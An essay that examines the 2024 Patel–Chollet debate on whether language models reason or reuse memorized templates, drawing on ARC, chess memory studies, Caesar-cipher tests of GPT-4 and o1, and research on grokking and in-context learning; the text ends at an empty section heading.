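# Is human reasoning also memorized templates? Dwarkesh Patel's challenge to François Chollet

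## What Patel and Chollet argued in June 2024

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training on a vast body of writing adjusts the model's weights, billions of internal numbers that stay fixed once training ends. A user can still show the model something new by putting examples or instructions in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The model can often use them to do a task, which researchers call in-context learning. There is a long-running dispute about whether such systems reason or only repeat what their training data contained. Much of it involves comparing the models with people, who also learn by repetition and have a stock of ready methods.

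François Chollet and Dwarkesh Patel argued over that comparison in June 2024. Chollet was then an AI researcher at Google, known for creating Keras, a software library for building neural networks. Patel, who studied computer science, hosts an interview podcast. Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, were launching a million-dollar prize for a system that could solve a set of puzzles Chollet had designed. In the episode, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Patel spent most of an hour and a half pressing Chollet on why failure at those puzzles should count for so much.

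Chollet introduced the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a paper that set out his whole view of the subject. He called the collection ARC, and it is now the first in a series named ARC-AGI, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, and one more input grid whose output is missing. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing output, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. Grids can be up to 30 cells by 30 and use at most ten colours. An answer with even one wrong cell scores nothing.

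In one of the paper's examples, each input shows a red shape and a blue shape apart, and in the matching output the red shape has slid over to touch the blue one. The last grid has the two shapes in new places, and the solver must draw the red one touching the blue. This requires only core knowledge, the basic notions of objects, number, space and simple physics that people have by early childhood. Chollet meant every puzzle to have its own rule, so that a memorized answer wouldn't help. Language models did badly on these puzzles in 2024, though by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the third version of the test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

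### Two senses of reasoning

Patel first argued that models already reason well on other tests. He cited GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which they scored about 95%, and read one out. A class has 30 students; a fifth of them are 12 years old, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11. How many are none of these ages? The answer is 11, since the three groups have 6, 10 and 3 students. Patel said that to get this right, a model still has to handle fractions, keep track of the whole problem and combine several calculations.

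Chollet replied that this depends on what "reasoning" means. A solver may have memorized a template, which is a method for a type of problem that it can apply to new values. Here the template would be to multiply the total by each fraction, add the results, and subtract the sum from the total. Recognizing that the template fits and running it with 30, a fifth, a third and a tenth is fetching, which Chollet was quite willing to let people call reasoning. But a solver with no template for the problem has to build one on the spot from pieces of methods it already has, which is program synthesis. Chollet considered this far harder and thought language models hardly did it at all.

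The same question can require one pupil to synthesize a method that another simply recalls. A pupil who can take a fraction of a number and subtract, but has never seen a question about what is left over, would have to synthesize the method, and a teacher couldn't tell from the answers which pupil had done so. For this reason, Chollet dismissed GSM8K as a memorization benchmark and thought that people who cite such scores confuse intelligence with skill, meaning how well a system does a given task, however it came to do so.

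### Intelligence as efficiency

The 2019 paper defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, after one has allowed for what it knew at the start, what it went through while learning, and how far the test departs from the practice. Skill by itself is weak evidence, Chollet argued, because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or with more training data. Simplified, his formula is:

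intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

The full version also weights each task by how much one values skill at it, and averages over the different courses of training the system might go through. The other three symbols are all defined using the length of the shortest program that does a job. S is the shortest program that performs the task well enough. H(S) is the length of the shortest description of S, and H(S | X) is the length of the shortest description of S when X is already available.

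- P, for priors, is the share of S that the learner already holds before training: [H(S) − H(S | starting state)] ÷ H(S). It is 0 if the starting state is no help and 1 if the solution is already there.
- E, for experience, is the information about S that training supplies. At each step one takes the drop in H(S | current state) that the new data makes possible, then adds up the drops and divides by H(S). Material that the learner has already absorbed adds nothing. A slow learner who needs the same lesson a hundred times has all hundred counted.
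- GD, for generalization difficulty, is the share of S still to be written by someone who has both the learner's starting state and the shortest program that was perfect in practice: H(S | starting state, practice solution) ÷ H(S). If the practice solution also passes the test, GD is 0.

In an example with invented numbers, two learners both reach a skill of 0.8 on new puzzles, with P = 0.2 and GD = 0.5. The first has seen three practice puzzles and learned a lot from each, for an E of 0.6. Its intelligence score is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.5. The second has seen a million puzzles and learned very little from each, but its E still adds up to 19.8, so its score is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 19.8), or 0.02. The first learner therefore scores 25 times higher on intelligence despite having the same skill. The gap would probably be wider in practice, because a method that is perfect on a million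 puzzles has very likely covered most of what the test contains. If that lowers GD to 0.1 for the second learner, its score falls to 0.004.

Nobody can compute these quantities for a person or a language model. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that no program can calculate H or even approximate it within a fixed error, and that GD depends heavily on the programming language used to measure length. A task's GD can be 1/100 in one language and close to 1 in another, because changing the language may add a million to both the numerator and denominator. Gurevich also doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though he finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. He thinks the mathematics can still motivate and inspire Chollet's approach if it is not taken literally. That seems the right way to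 use the formula here, since it shows which things the account has to include.

### Patel's parity argument

Patel answered the distinction between fetching and synthesis by pointing at schools. Nobody shows a baby the axioms of set theory and gets a mathematician. Children have years of pre-algebra, then a year of going through the same kinds of problem in algebra, then geometry, then calculus. Models had to drill too, he said, and pre-training was their drill. Later he turned the point into a complaint about words. Put in steps, the argument runs as follows:

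1. People acquire most of their methods through long practice on problems of the same type.
2. When a child can afterwards solve any algebra problem, we say that the child has learned algebra. Nobody says that the child has memorized it.
3. A language model, after practice of its own, solves the same range of problems.
4. So what we call learning in the child we should not call memorization in the model.

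This parity argument aims to show only that one popular reason for denying that models are intelligent also applies to people. The complaint about vocabulary has some independent support from Chen (2026), who argues in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that a definition becomes less exact when its words mean different things for people and machines, and uses "memory" as the example.

The argument depends most on its third step, which equal performance is not enough to establish. Chollet had already argued in his paper that the same achievement is evidence of different things in different systems. If a person plays chess well, we can infer general intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the person must have used a general ability to learn it. A machine may have acquired the skill in another way. Patel could answer that both learned through drill, but then the amount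 of drill matters, because Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

Patel's second argument does not rely on how people learn. Chollet had admitted that a model trained on hundreds of millions of generated ARC-like puzzles might beat the test without any intelligence in his sense. If that works for everything that supposedly requires intelligence, Patel asked, "then what good is intelligence?" He was questioning whether intelligence as Chollet defined it is worth having. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist whom Gurevich consulted, asked a related question about the definition: what real-world phenomenon is it meant to capture?

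It is not quite clear how far Patel believed all this. He said twice in the recording that he was playing devil's advocate, and he admitted that his more optimistic friends' explanations for the ARC failures had seemed contrived to him. A year later he wrote, in an essay quoted in *Dwarkesh's problems with LLMs* (2025), that models lack some fundamental capabilities needed for humanlike work. Yet he also told Chollet that he denied the premise that models only memorize. This is a different and stronger claim than the parity argument, which is that people memorize too. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other, as Chollet in effect did.

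### What Chollet granted and what he did not

Chollet conceded much of Patel's point about people. He said that any new method is built from older pieces, so effective reasoning requires memory. A child who learns to add memorizes a procedure and reapplies it, and in such cases, he said, people do the same thing as the model. "What you learn in school is mostly memorization," he added. Even someone proving a theorem relies on the shape of proofs they have seen before, as well as on deliberate search. In his view, human thought is always a mixture of memory and search.

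Chollet denied that people are limited to memorized templates. He argued that they can also cope with situations that neither their own lives nor their evolutionary history prepared them for, and he thought that every ordinary day contains some. In response to the brute-force argument, he agreed that in a world that never changed, one could memorize a response to everything and would not need intelligence. Many insects manage with behaviour fixed in their genes, and if the human environment had been equally predictable, evolution would have fixed the right behaviours in our genes too. He compared life to a strategy game in which part of the map is dark and the explored part may have changed since the player last looked. A player who knew the whole map could memorize every route, but nobody knows the whole map. In posts collected in the forum thread *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, he described current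 AI as an attempt to avoid ever needing intelligence by preparing for everything.

This reply makes two arguments, and the weaker one is that the space of possible tasks is infinite, so a model trained on millions of tasks has seen practically none of it. But people have seen practically none of it either, and Chollet himself argues in his paper that the human mind is unsuited to most conceivable tasks. For instance, people are very good at finding short routes through a set of points, but when the aim is the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. The infinite number of possible tasks therefore cannot be what separates people from models. What matters is whether a finite store of templates covers the tasks people actually meet, which is an empirical question.

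The argument from change is better. A store of methods filled last year contains none made for a situation that first arises today. Developers can retrain the model, but then much of the adapting happens outside it. The 2019 paper says that when an engineer writes a program to solve one IQ puzzle, the only intelligence at work is the engineer's, and retraining by hand looks like a milder case of the same thing. But the argument does not show that a fixed store must fail whenever something is new, since old methods can often be extended to new situations. Patel saw this and complained that when models do handle novelty, Chollet just calls it interpolation, which means filling in between cases already seen. Chollet answered that interpolation can handle some kinds of novelty but not all, and that if it could handle all of them, models would already be AGI.

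In *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, JWS (2024) suggests that Patel was annoyed because he took Chollet to be defining models as incapable of generalizing. JWS thinks Chollet's deeper claim is that the world is too unpredictable for any amount of preparation, and that without this belief Chollet would be much closer to the people who expect scale to be enough. If that is right, the two men disagreed less about models than it sounded. Chollet accepted that models generalize to some degree, and that memorization could automate a great many jobs as long as the work stays the same. When Patel suggested that models and people lie on one spectrum, with models covering the earliest part, Chollet said, "I think so."

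They still differed on whether bigger models move along that spectrum. Patel thought that larger models pick up more general ways of reasoning. Chollet said that GPT-4 had more skills than its predecessors but the same degree of generalization, because a curve fitted to data can only generalize close to that data. Generalizing further, he said, would require adding a search through possible programs. Patel granted that models rely more than people do on having seen everything, and that generalization is the basis of intelligence. "The crux is how much of that is happening in the models," he said. JWS, who openly sides with Chollet, objects that Patel did little more on this point than repeat that enough interpolation amounts to intelligence, which assumes the point at issue. The objection is fair to some of the exchange, though Chollet's "if it were, then LLMs would be AGI" is also a weak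 argument.

Part of the disagreement is also about what counts as intelligence. JWS describes Patel as judging intelligence by its outputs and Chollet as judging it by the process. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds the same split among definitions of AGI. On the same evidence, a claim that current systems had reached AGI passed under a definition based on performance and failed under one based on skill acquisition. More test results would not have settled this part of the disagreement between Patel and Chollet. Chollet's paper presents his definition as a useful one, and he never said it was the only legitimate one.

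### The parity argument under Chollet's definition

Even if one accepts the definition, Patel's parity argument holds for an educated adult and a trained model, both as they are now, on the fractions problem. Each already has the template, so P is close to 1, GD is close to 0, and the formula gives both a score of roughly zero. By this measure, answering "11" shows skill but no intelligence in either case. Chollet concedes the point in his remark about children learning to add.

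The result changes if the comparison includes how each acquired the template. It then starts with the person at birth and the model before training, when its weights are random. Patel's years of drill count toward the person's experience, E, and pre-training counts toward the model's. Only relevant and new information counts, so the cartoons a child watched and the recipes a model read add nothing to E for a fractions problem. Counting the drill narrows the gap, but the person comes out well ahead because the model has needed far more worked mathematics than any pupil could get through.

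Patel's best reply draws on evolution. Early in the interview he remarked that our ancestors had billions of years to learn about physical space, while models had only just begun to train on images. If evolution counts as training, a newborn already has a great deal of it. Chollet's paper argues that natural selection transfers information very slowly, and only about features of the environment that matter for survival and stay stable over long periods, so the knowledge it has given us is probably small and largely shared with other primates. The formula also supports him, because P measures how much useful information a newborn has, regardless of how long it took to evolve. If a billion years left only a little, P is small. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) considers it a strength of such a definition that it takes into account the skills natural selection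 has built into animals.

But if that rule lets us take a newborn as given and ignore what went into producing it, it must also let us take a trained model as given. All of the model's pre-training then counts only toward P, which can never exceed 1, and no longer toward E.

Inborn ways of learning, such as the expectation that events have causes, raise a further difficulty. Chollet does not count these against people, because they are the intelligence he wants to measure. Only inborn knowledge goes into P. But he admits in a footnote to the same paper that the line between the two is subjective, since knowledge makes learning easier. Patel claimed that large-scale pre-training makes a model better at learning new things. If it does, and if the learning ability that evolution gave people counts as theirs, it is hard to see why the learning ability that pre-training gives a model should not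 count as the model's.

The lines between these categories can move, as they do for core knowledge. "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019) treats core knowledge as innate. In the interview, Chollet said that people are born with some of it and acquire most of it in their first three or four years, which moves most of it from priors to experience. When Patel objected that he understood puzzles about bouncing lines partly because he had played arcade games like Pong, Chollet said that bouncing was core knowledge too.

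The parity argument therefore depends on the starting point chosen for the comparison, which the definition does not specify. For a fair comparison, the paper requires the same range of tasks, the same target skill level, and similar prior knowledge. An adult and a language model doing school mathematics do not have similar prior knowledge. The comparison becomes fairer if both get the same few examples of a task that requires only core knowledge and for which neither has a template. Years of schooling and terabytes of text then matter only through their effect on the ability to learn, and it makes little difference whether anyone calls the earlier stages learning or memorization.

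## Reusing a stored method, in people and in language models

People and language models both have templates for many tasks, and retrieving one is often enough. Mistakes in recognizing the type of problem are the hardest to spot, because the solver can still retrieve a template, fill in the values and calculate correctly.

Suppose that in Patel's class of 30 students, a fifth play the violin, a third play the piano and a tenth play both. How many play neither? The numbers are the same as in the question about ages, and the wording is similar. Someone who reuses the template for that question will get 11 again. The arithmetic is correct, but the method is wrong here because the three students who play both instruments are already among the six violinists and the ten pianists. So 13 students play at least one instrument, and 17 play neither.

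A person in a hurry could make this mistake as easily as a model. A single answer, right or wrong, is weak evidence of what a solver has stored, so an experimenter has to vary how familiar a task is while keeping its difficulty about the same. Psychologists did this with chess positions in the 1970s, and AI researchers have since done it with ciphers.

### Chess

Patel had started to describe a study of chess grandmasters when Chollet cut in to call it an excellent example, because chess "at the highest level, is all about memorization."

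In the classic experiment, reported in *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

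The master evidently didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that strong players see familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and that each chunk takes up only one place in short-term memory. A player who can hold about five chunks of four or five pieces each can remember 20 pieces or more. The chunks do not seem to be memories of particular games. The master recognized four of nine further positions and placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those, but did almost as well on the other five, with 79%.

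Chase and Simon tested only three players, and their study probably understated stronger players' advantage on random boards. Pooled data from several experiments show a fairly reliable advantage there, perhaps because a few familiar groups of pieces turn up by chance. But the large advantage on real positions is well established, and Chase and Simon were repeating earlier work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot.

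Chunks turned out to be too small to explain everything experts can do. *Templates in chess memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) describes a master who practised until he could reproduce nine boards, with as many as 160 pieces in the right places. Seven chunks of five pieces would account for only 35. Gobet and Simon suggested that experts also have templates in long-term memory, each with a fixed core and slots that the player can quickly fill with details of the position. Chollet uses the word in a similar way, but for methods of solving problems rather than a way of remembering boards.

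Remembering a board is also different from finding a good move on it. De Groot found that masters consider about as many possibilities as weaker players do, and that their advantage lies in which moves they consider. But practice can improve search as well as recognition. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, found that people planned further ahead as they gained expertise in a simpler game, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. Thirty people played against computer opponents over five sessions. The researchers fitted a computer model of look-ahead search to each person's moves and used it to estimate how far ahead the person was planning.

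Planning depth rose with practice. The players gained an average of 90 points on the Elo rating scale, also used in chess, of which an estimated 36 came from deeper planning and 46 from fewer lapses of attention. Depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game. These estimates depend on the computer model roughly matching how people think, though it also predicted their response times and eye movements to some extent.

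Deeper planning may rely on recognition. Experienced players were better at reconstructing the features of a position that matter for evaluating it, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that this lets them evaluate more positions in the same time. Gobet had already argued in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997) that templates can help a chess player search, for example by letting the player search through templates as well as moves.

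So Chollet's "all about memorization" probably goes too far, if the way people improve at a small game also applies to grandmasters. But looking ahead isn't program synthesis either. A player who considers a move, the likely reply and the answer to that reply may be finding a new line of play with the same procedure they have used on every board for years.

### Counting through the alphabet

With enough practice, people may stop running a method and just remember its results. In *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic*, Logan and Klapp (1991) had people check equations such as A + 2 = C, which is true because C comes two letters after A. In the first of their four experiments, they trained people on 40 such facts. People new to the task have to count along the alphabet, but after practice they can recall that A + 2 is C, much as most adults recall that 7 + 5 is 12.

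Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposes that the change happens because each encounter with a problem leaves a separate memory. As these memories build up, retrieval becomes faster, and people eventually rely on it instead of counting. This requires the same problem to always have the same answer. Some psychologists reject this explanation and think that people still count, but too fast to notice.

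If Logan is right, a well-practised adult has a store of particular cases very like the one Chollet attributes to language models. Having seen A + 2 a hundred times doesn't directly help with A + 9, but the adult can still count from A to J. An unfamiliar case therefore makes a person slower, whereas a system that had stored only particular cases would have no other method to use.

### The Caesar cipher

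A Caesar cipher also adds a number to a letter, and Chollet used this cipher as evidence that models memorize. The sender moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. Chollet told Patel that models could handle shifts of three or five, because examples on the internet often use those numbers, but would fail with an arbitrary number like nine. He argued that a model that could put together the general method would succeed with any number. Patel replied, "I think this is true of humans as well."

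To decode the word ADUN with a shift of 9, number the letters from 1 to 26, subtract 9 from each, and add 26 whenever the result is below 1:

- A: 1 − 9 = −8, and −8 + 26 = 18, which is R
- D: 4 − 9 = −5, and −5 + 26 = 21, which is U
- U: 21 − 9 = 12, which is L
- N: 14 − 9 = 5, which is E

The word is RULE. With a shift of 3, the sender would have written UXOH, and the receiver would subtract 3 instead of 9. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) points out that the cipher is useful for research because the shifts that are common online are not simply the easiest ones. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, and shifts of 1 and 3 are common in tutorials.

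In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on all 25 shifts of the Caesar cipher with 100 ordinary sentences. They told the model which shift to use and gave it a worked example. It decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It got less than 3% right with every other shift, including 5, which Chollet had taken for a common number. It scored 2% with a shift of 2, which is hard to explain if it was counting letters.

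GPT-4's mistakes also looked different from counting errors. Given the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Someone who miscounts will get a few letters wrong but is unlikely to produce a different sentence in good English. The model had produced likely text when the task required an exact calculation. Even with the familiar shift of 13, its accuracy fell from 51% to 13% when the right answer was an improbable string of words.

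So Chollet was broadly right about the models of the time, at least when they answered straight away. In a later version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found the same kinds of effect in five models. They note that accuracy can rise a good deal when a model writes out its reasoning first. They also say that they are comparing easier tasks with harder ones, and do not claim that models cannot do the harder ones.

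*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) shows the effect of written working. When asked to decode real English text, GPT-4o wrote out the letters one by one without being told to, and got 100% right with a shift of 3 and 68% with a shift of 9. When asked to encode, it gave only the final answer, and scored 64% and 0%. Musawi and Lu also asked it for a complete table of letter substitutions followed by the finished text. Virtually all of its tables were usable, and the usable ones were correct, but with a shift of 9 only 2% of the finished texts were correct. In these cases the model had retrieved the right method and then failed to carry it out. Musawi and Lu attribute the gap between shifts to familiar examples in the training data, which is plausible but doesn't explain how a model can write a correct table and then fail to apply it.

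OpenAI trained its o1 model to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of o1 some of the tests that earlier models had taken. GPT-4 had scored 76% at forming a word from the first letters of a list of words, and 3% at using the second letters. o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. On shift ciphers, it did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 when the answer was a likely sentence, but better with the familiar 13 when the answer was less likely. Its accuracy on the cipher task still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable.

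Even when o1 was equally accurate on the two shifts, it wrote a much longer chain of thought for the shift of 12. Under Logan's theory, we would expect a person who had practised only one of the shifts to get both right but take longer on the unfamiliar one. The resemblance may extend beyond ciphers. According to MIT News, researchers at MIT's McGovern Institute found that the kinds of problem that take people longest are also the ones on which reasoning models do the most processing. But people and models could still be solving those problems in different ways.

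The next generation of reasoning models closed most of the gap. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 on seven-letter words in all 25 shifts. With a short, plain prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini got 94% right at its lowest reasoning setting and 98% at its highest. GPT-4o got 80%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B got 44%. A model that could decode only the three most common shifts would score no more than 12% on this test, so Chollet's description no longer fits. The wording of the prompt still mattered a great deal. When the researchers told o3-mini to settle on a strategy first, its score at the highest setting fell to 25%. Chen and colleagues attributed the drop to answers in the wrong format.

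Language models still had trouble with harder ciphers in 2025. *CipherBank* (2025) found that every model it tested made frequent reasoning errors on the Vigenère cipher, in which the shift changes from one letter to the next. The models also often got names wrong.

Patel's reply about humans is harder to assess because none of these cipher experiments included people. McCoy and colleagues wrote that if a person could decode a message with a shift of 13, we might assume they knew the method and could use any other shift equally well. This assumption is reasonable, but they did not test it. The closest human evidence comes from alphabet arithmetic, and it suggests that Patel was half right. People probably would be quicker with a shift they had practised. But if they had time and could count, they would hardly drop from 76% to 2% because the shift had changed from 3 to 2.

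Chollet's view of what the cipher measures also has a problem. A model that succeeds with every shift may have stored all 25 substitution tables, which contain only 650 pairs of letters, or it may have stored the general method, which any tutorial on the subject explains. Using that method with a shift of 9 is fetching by Chollet's own definition, because the solver puts a new value into a template it already has. Success with a shift of 9 is therefore no evidence that a model can synthesize the method, although failure was fair evidence that it could not, since a model that could would presumably have done so. The test measures how general the stored template is, in particular whether it allows the shift to vary.

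*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) examines which training documents influence a model's reasoning. As its title indicates, it points to documents that convey how to do something. For a cipher, that would be an explanation of how to shift letters rather than an already decoded message. A model that learns from such explanations has acquired something more useful than a list of answers, but it may still only be retrieving a stored method. The same is largely true of a pupil who learns from the worked examples in a textbook.

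### The programmer's first day

For an example from ordinary work, Patel asked when a boss would notice that a language model had secretly replaced a remote programmer. "Probably on the first day," Chollet said. He thought that software development meant constantly dealing with new problems, and that programmers were using models mainly for snippets for common tasks. Patel objected that a user could change arbitrary details of a request, such as the kind of server the program had to run on, and the model would adapt. Chollet answered that if this were true, there would be no software engineers left.

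That doesn't follow, because a company might keep its engineers to decide what to build, check the code and take responsibility when it fails, even if a model could write any program they described. Chollet also predicted that there would be more software engineers by 2029. He may be right, but the number will depend on how much software people want as well as on what models can do.

Models write much better code now than they did in June 2024, but the time it takes a boss to notice still cannot settle what Patel and Chollet disagreed about. For example, an online shop might sometimes charge customers twice because they clicked the payment button twice. A standard fix is to give each order its own identifier and ignore any second request with the same one. One programmer may remember this fix and another may work it out in an afternoon, but the boss cannot tell from the finished code whether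 it was remembered or worked out.

With ciphers, researchers could choose the shift and estimate how often each one appeared online. Nobody has comparable figures for the tasks in a programmer's week. A fault that seems unique to one company may have thousands of near copies in a model's training data, and the company cannot check. Failures are also hard to interpret. A model that produces broken code may have lacked a suitable method, picked the wrong one, as the solver who answered 11 did, or run the right one badly, as GPT-4o did with its substitution tables.

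The same uncertainty applies to human programmers. Chollet remarked that some of them might just be copying from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and an employer who judged only the results might never find out. Much of programming probably lies between fetching and synthesis, because the programmer knows all the pieces but has never combined them in quite that way.

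## How a store of methods can cover new tasks

In the interview, Patel denied that models only memorize. He argued that training makes large models able to generalize efficiently because it compresses many methods into fewer, more general ones. A model can then apply these to a task that wasn't in its training data, with only the prompt as guidance. If so, a finite store doesn't need a separate method for every task. Chollet agreed with a good part of this.

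### Grokking and compression

Patel's evidence for compression was grokking, in which a neural network first memorizes its training examples and fails on all others, then begins to get the others right after much more training. Researchers often study this with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. On a clock with 97 numbers, there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums, so a researcher can train a network on 3,000 of them and test it on the other 6,409.

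Chollet called grokking an instance of the minimum description length principle, the idea that the shortest program that accounts for the data will generalize best. In the usual version, the best program is the one with the smallest total length, counting both the program and any corrections needed to reproduce the data exactly.

An answer from 0 to 96 takes about 6.6 bits, so a list of answers to the 3,000 training sums takes about 19,800 bits and is no use for any other sum. The rule "add the numbers, and subtract 97 if the result is 97 or more" might take 400 bits, and it covers every sum. With only 20 training sums, the list would take 132 bits, so memorizing would be better under the principle. The rule becomes shorter than the list at about 61 sums.

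Networks don't store rules as sentences. The pressure towards simplicity comes from regularization, a set of methods that discourage complicated solutions. One method, weight decay, keeps shrinking the network's weights during training. Chollet therefore described grokking as "memorization plus regularization." When Patel asked whether that was just another name for generalization, Chollet said it "absolutely leads to generalization."

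Patel then applied the same reasoning to skills. If one rule takes less space to store than thousands of sums, one program for many skills should take less space than a program for each, and bigger models should move towards general problem-solving ability. Chollet agreed that models store reusable pieces and express new programs in terms of old ones, but the two disagreed about the cause. Patel thought that a network needs spare parameters before it generalizes this way, and that current models had too few for everything people want from them. Chollet thought that models compress because they have too few parameters.

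After this exchange, we can no longer infer much about a system's limits by calling what it does memorization. But grokking doesn't answer Chollet's objection that a fitted curve only generalizes close to its data. All 9,409 sums use the same operation, and a network that has grokked addition still can't multiply. It has learned a template that works for any two numbers, much like a cipher template that works for any shift.

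### How variety in training changes the method

The best evidence on Patel's claim about new tasks comes from small models, because researchers can control everything in their training. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict numbers. In each task, the number was a weighted sum of eight inputs plus random noise, and the weights were hidden from the model. With just two weights, say 2 and −1, the inputs 3 and 1 would give 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 before noise. The prompt contained up to 16 examples from one task, and the model had to predict each output from the examples before it. The researchers varied how many different sets of weights appeared in training, then tested the models on new sets.

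They compared the models with two ideal solvers. One of them, which we can call the selector, knows the training tasks and nothing else. It measures how badly each known task fits the examples so far, and gives that task a share proportional to

exp(−E ÷ 2σ²)

where E is the sum of the squared errors and σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 here. If the store contains two tasks with errors of 0.5 and 2, their shares are about 95% and 5%, and the selector predicts with that blend. This is close to a mathematical version of fetching. The other solver is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works out the weights from the examples and allows them to take any value.

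With up to about 64 training tasks, the models behaved like the selector and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks rose, they behaved more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more examples of each task made a model more like the selector below that threshold and more like ridge regression above it. Models above the threshold solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression can, but did somewhat worse on the training tasks, where the selector is the best possible solver.

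The threshold was also surprisingly low. Going from eight weights to 32 raised it only about fourfold, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights. Weight decay lowered the threshold, and adding capacity to small models raised it. This fits Chollet's explanation of compression better than Patel's, since models with less room to memorize switched to the general method at a lower threshold.

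The experiment supports Patel on the main point, because a finite set of tasks taught the models a method for tasks outside the set. Chollet could answer that ridge regression is a template whose slots are the weights, and that a model trained only on such problems has learned to solve such problems. Both points are true, but we would say the same of Patel's child who has learned algebra.

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a model on a mixture of straight lines and waves. Given a few points from either, the model identified which it was and continued it well. They then tested it on a kind of task it hadn't been trained on, a weighted sum of the two, which looks like a wave running along a slope. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated but erratic when both contributed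 substantially. The model had a good method for each part but couldn't combine them. It also failed on waves of extreme frequency, which would have made up about a hundred of its billion training examples.

A person who knows both shapes would probably see a wave on a slope, though Yadlowsky and colleagues didn't test people. It's also unclear how far the result extends to language models. Their model had 9.5 million parameters and handled plain numbers. A model they tried to train to read the numbers as tokens, as a language model would, barely learned.

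However, models can sometimes solve tasks that had zero probability during training. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) describes conditions under which varied training makes this possible. The models first learned the tasks' shared structure and then picked up the differences much faster. So a task can be new in one respect and familiar in another, and less was familiar in the experiments with lines and waves.

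Later work also complicates the grokking story. For *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained models on three kinds of problem. With a moderate variety of tasks, the models often did the reverse of grokking: they learned the general method first and later replaced it with memorized tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between how well a strategy predicts the training data and how complex it is, which is close to the trade-off in minimum description length. In modular addition, the rule already gets every training sum right, so memorizing the sums can't improve the predictions. But with a limited set of noisy tasks, knowing exactly which tasks exist does improve the predictions, and with enough data the improvement outweighs the extra complexity.

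Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, worked out when the change should happen in a simple model of text. Each document has one of D topics, and a topic is just a set of frequencies for the K words in the vocabulary. The general method ignores the topics and estimates the probability of a word as

(times the word has appeared + 1) ÷ (words so far + K)

With a vocabulary of four words, if "rain" is three of the first six words in a document, its estimated probability of coming next is 4 ÷ 10. The specialized method learns the word frequencies for every topic, which means about D × K numbers. Its remaining error is proportional to D × K divided by the number of words in the training data, so it needs far more than one training word for each number. In one of the paper's examples, with 512 topics and 32 words, D × K is 16,384. The amount of data the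 general method needs doesn't depend on the number of topics, so that method prevails for longer when there are more topics. Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, followed these predictions closely.

Cagnetta and Christensen argue that, with unlimited data and training, any sufficiently powerful model must end up specialized. Raventós and colleagues trained some models four times as long without seeing the threshold move, and concluded that the models above it were learning in a fundamentally different way. Their training may not have been long enough, although the two experiments used different tasks. In either case, extra training on the same tasks can make a model less general, so Patel's argument holds only if the variety of tasks grows along with the amount of data, and nobody knows how to count the tasks in ordinary text.

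### Large stores and deep searches

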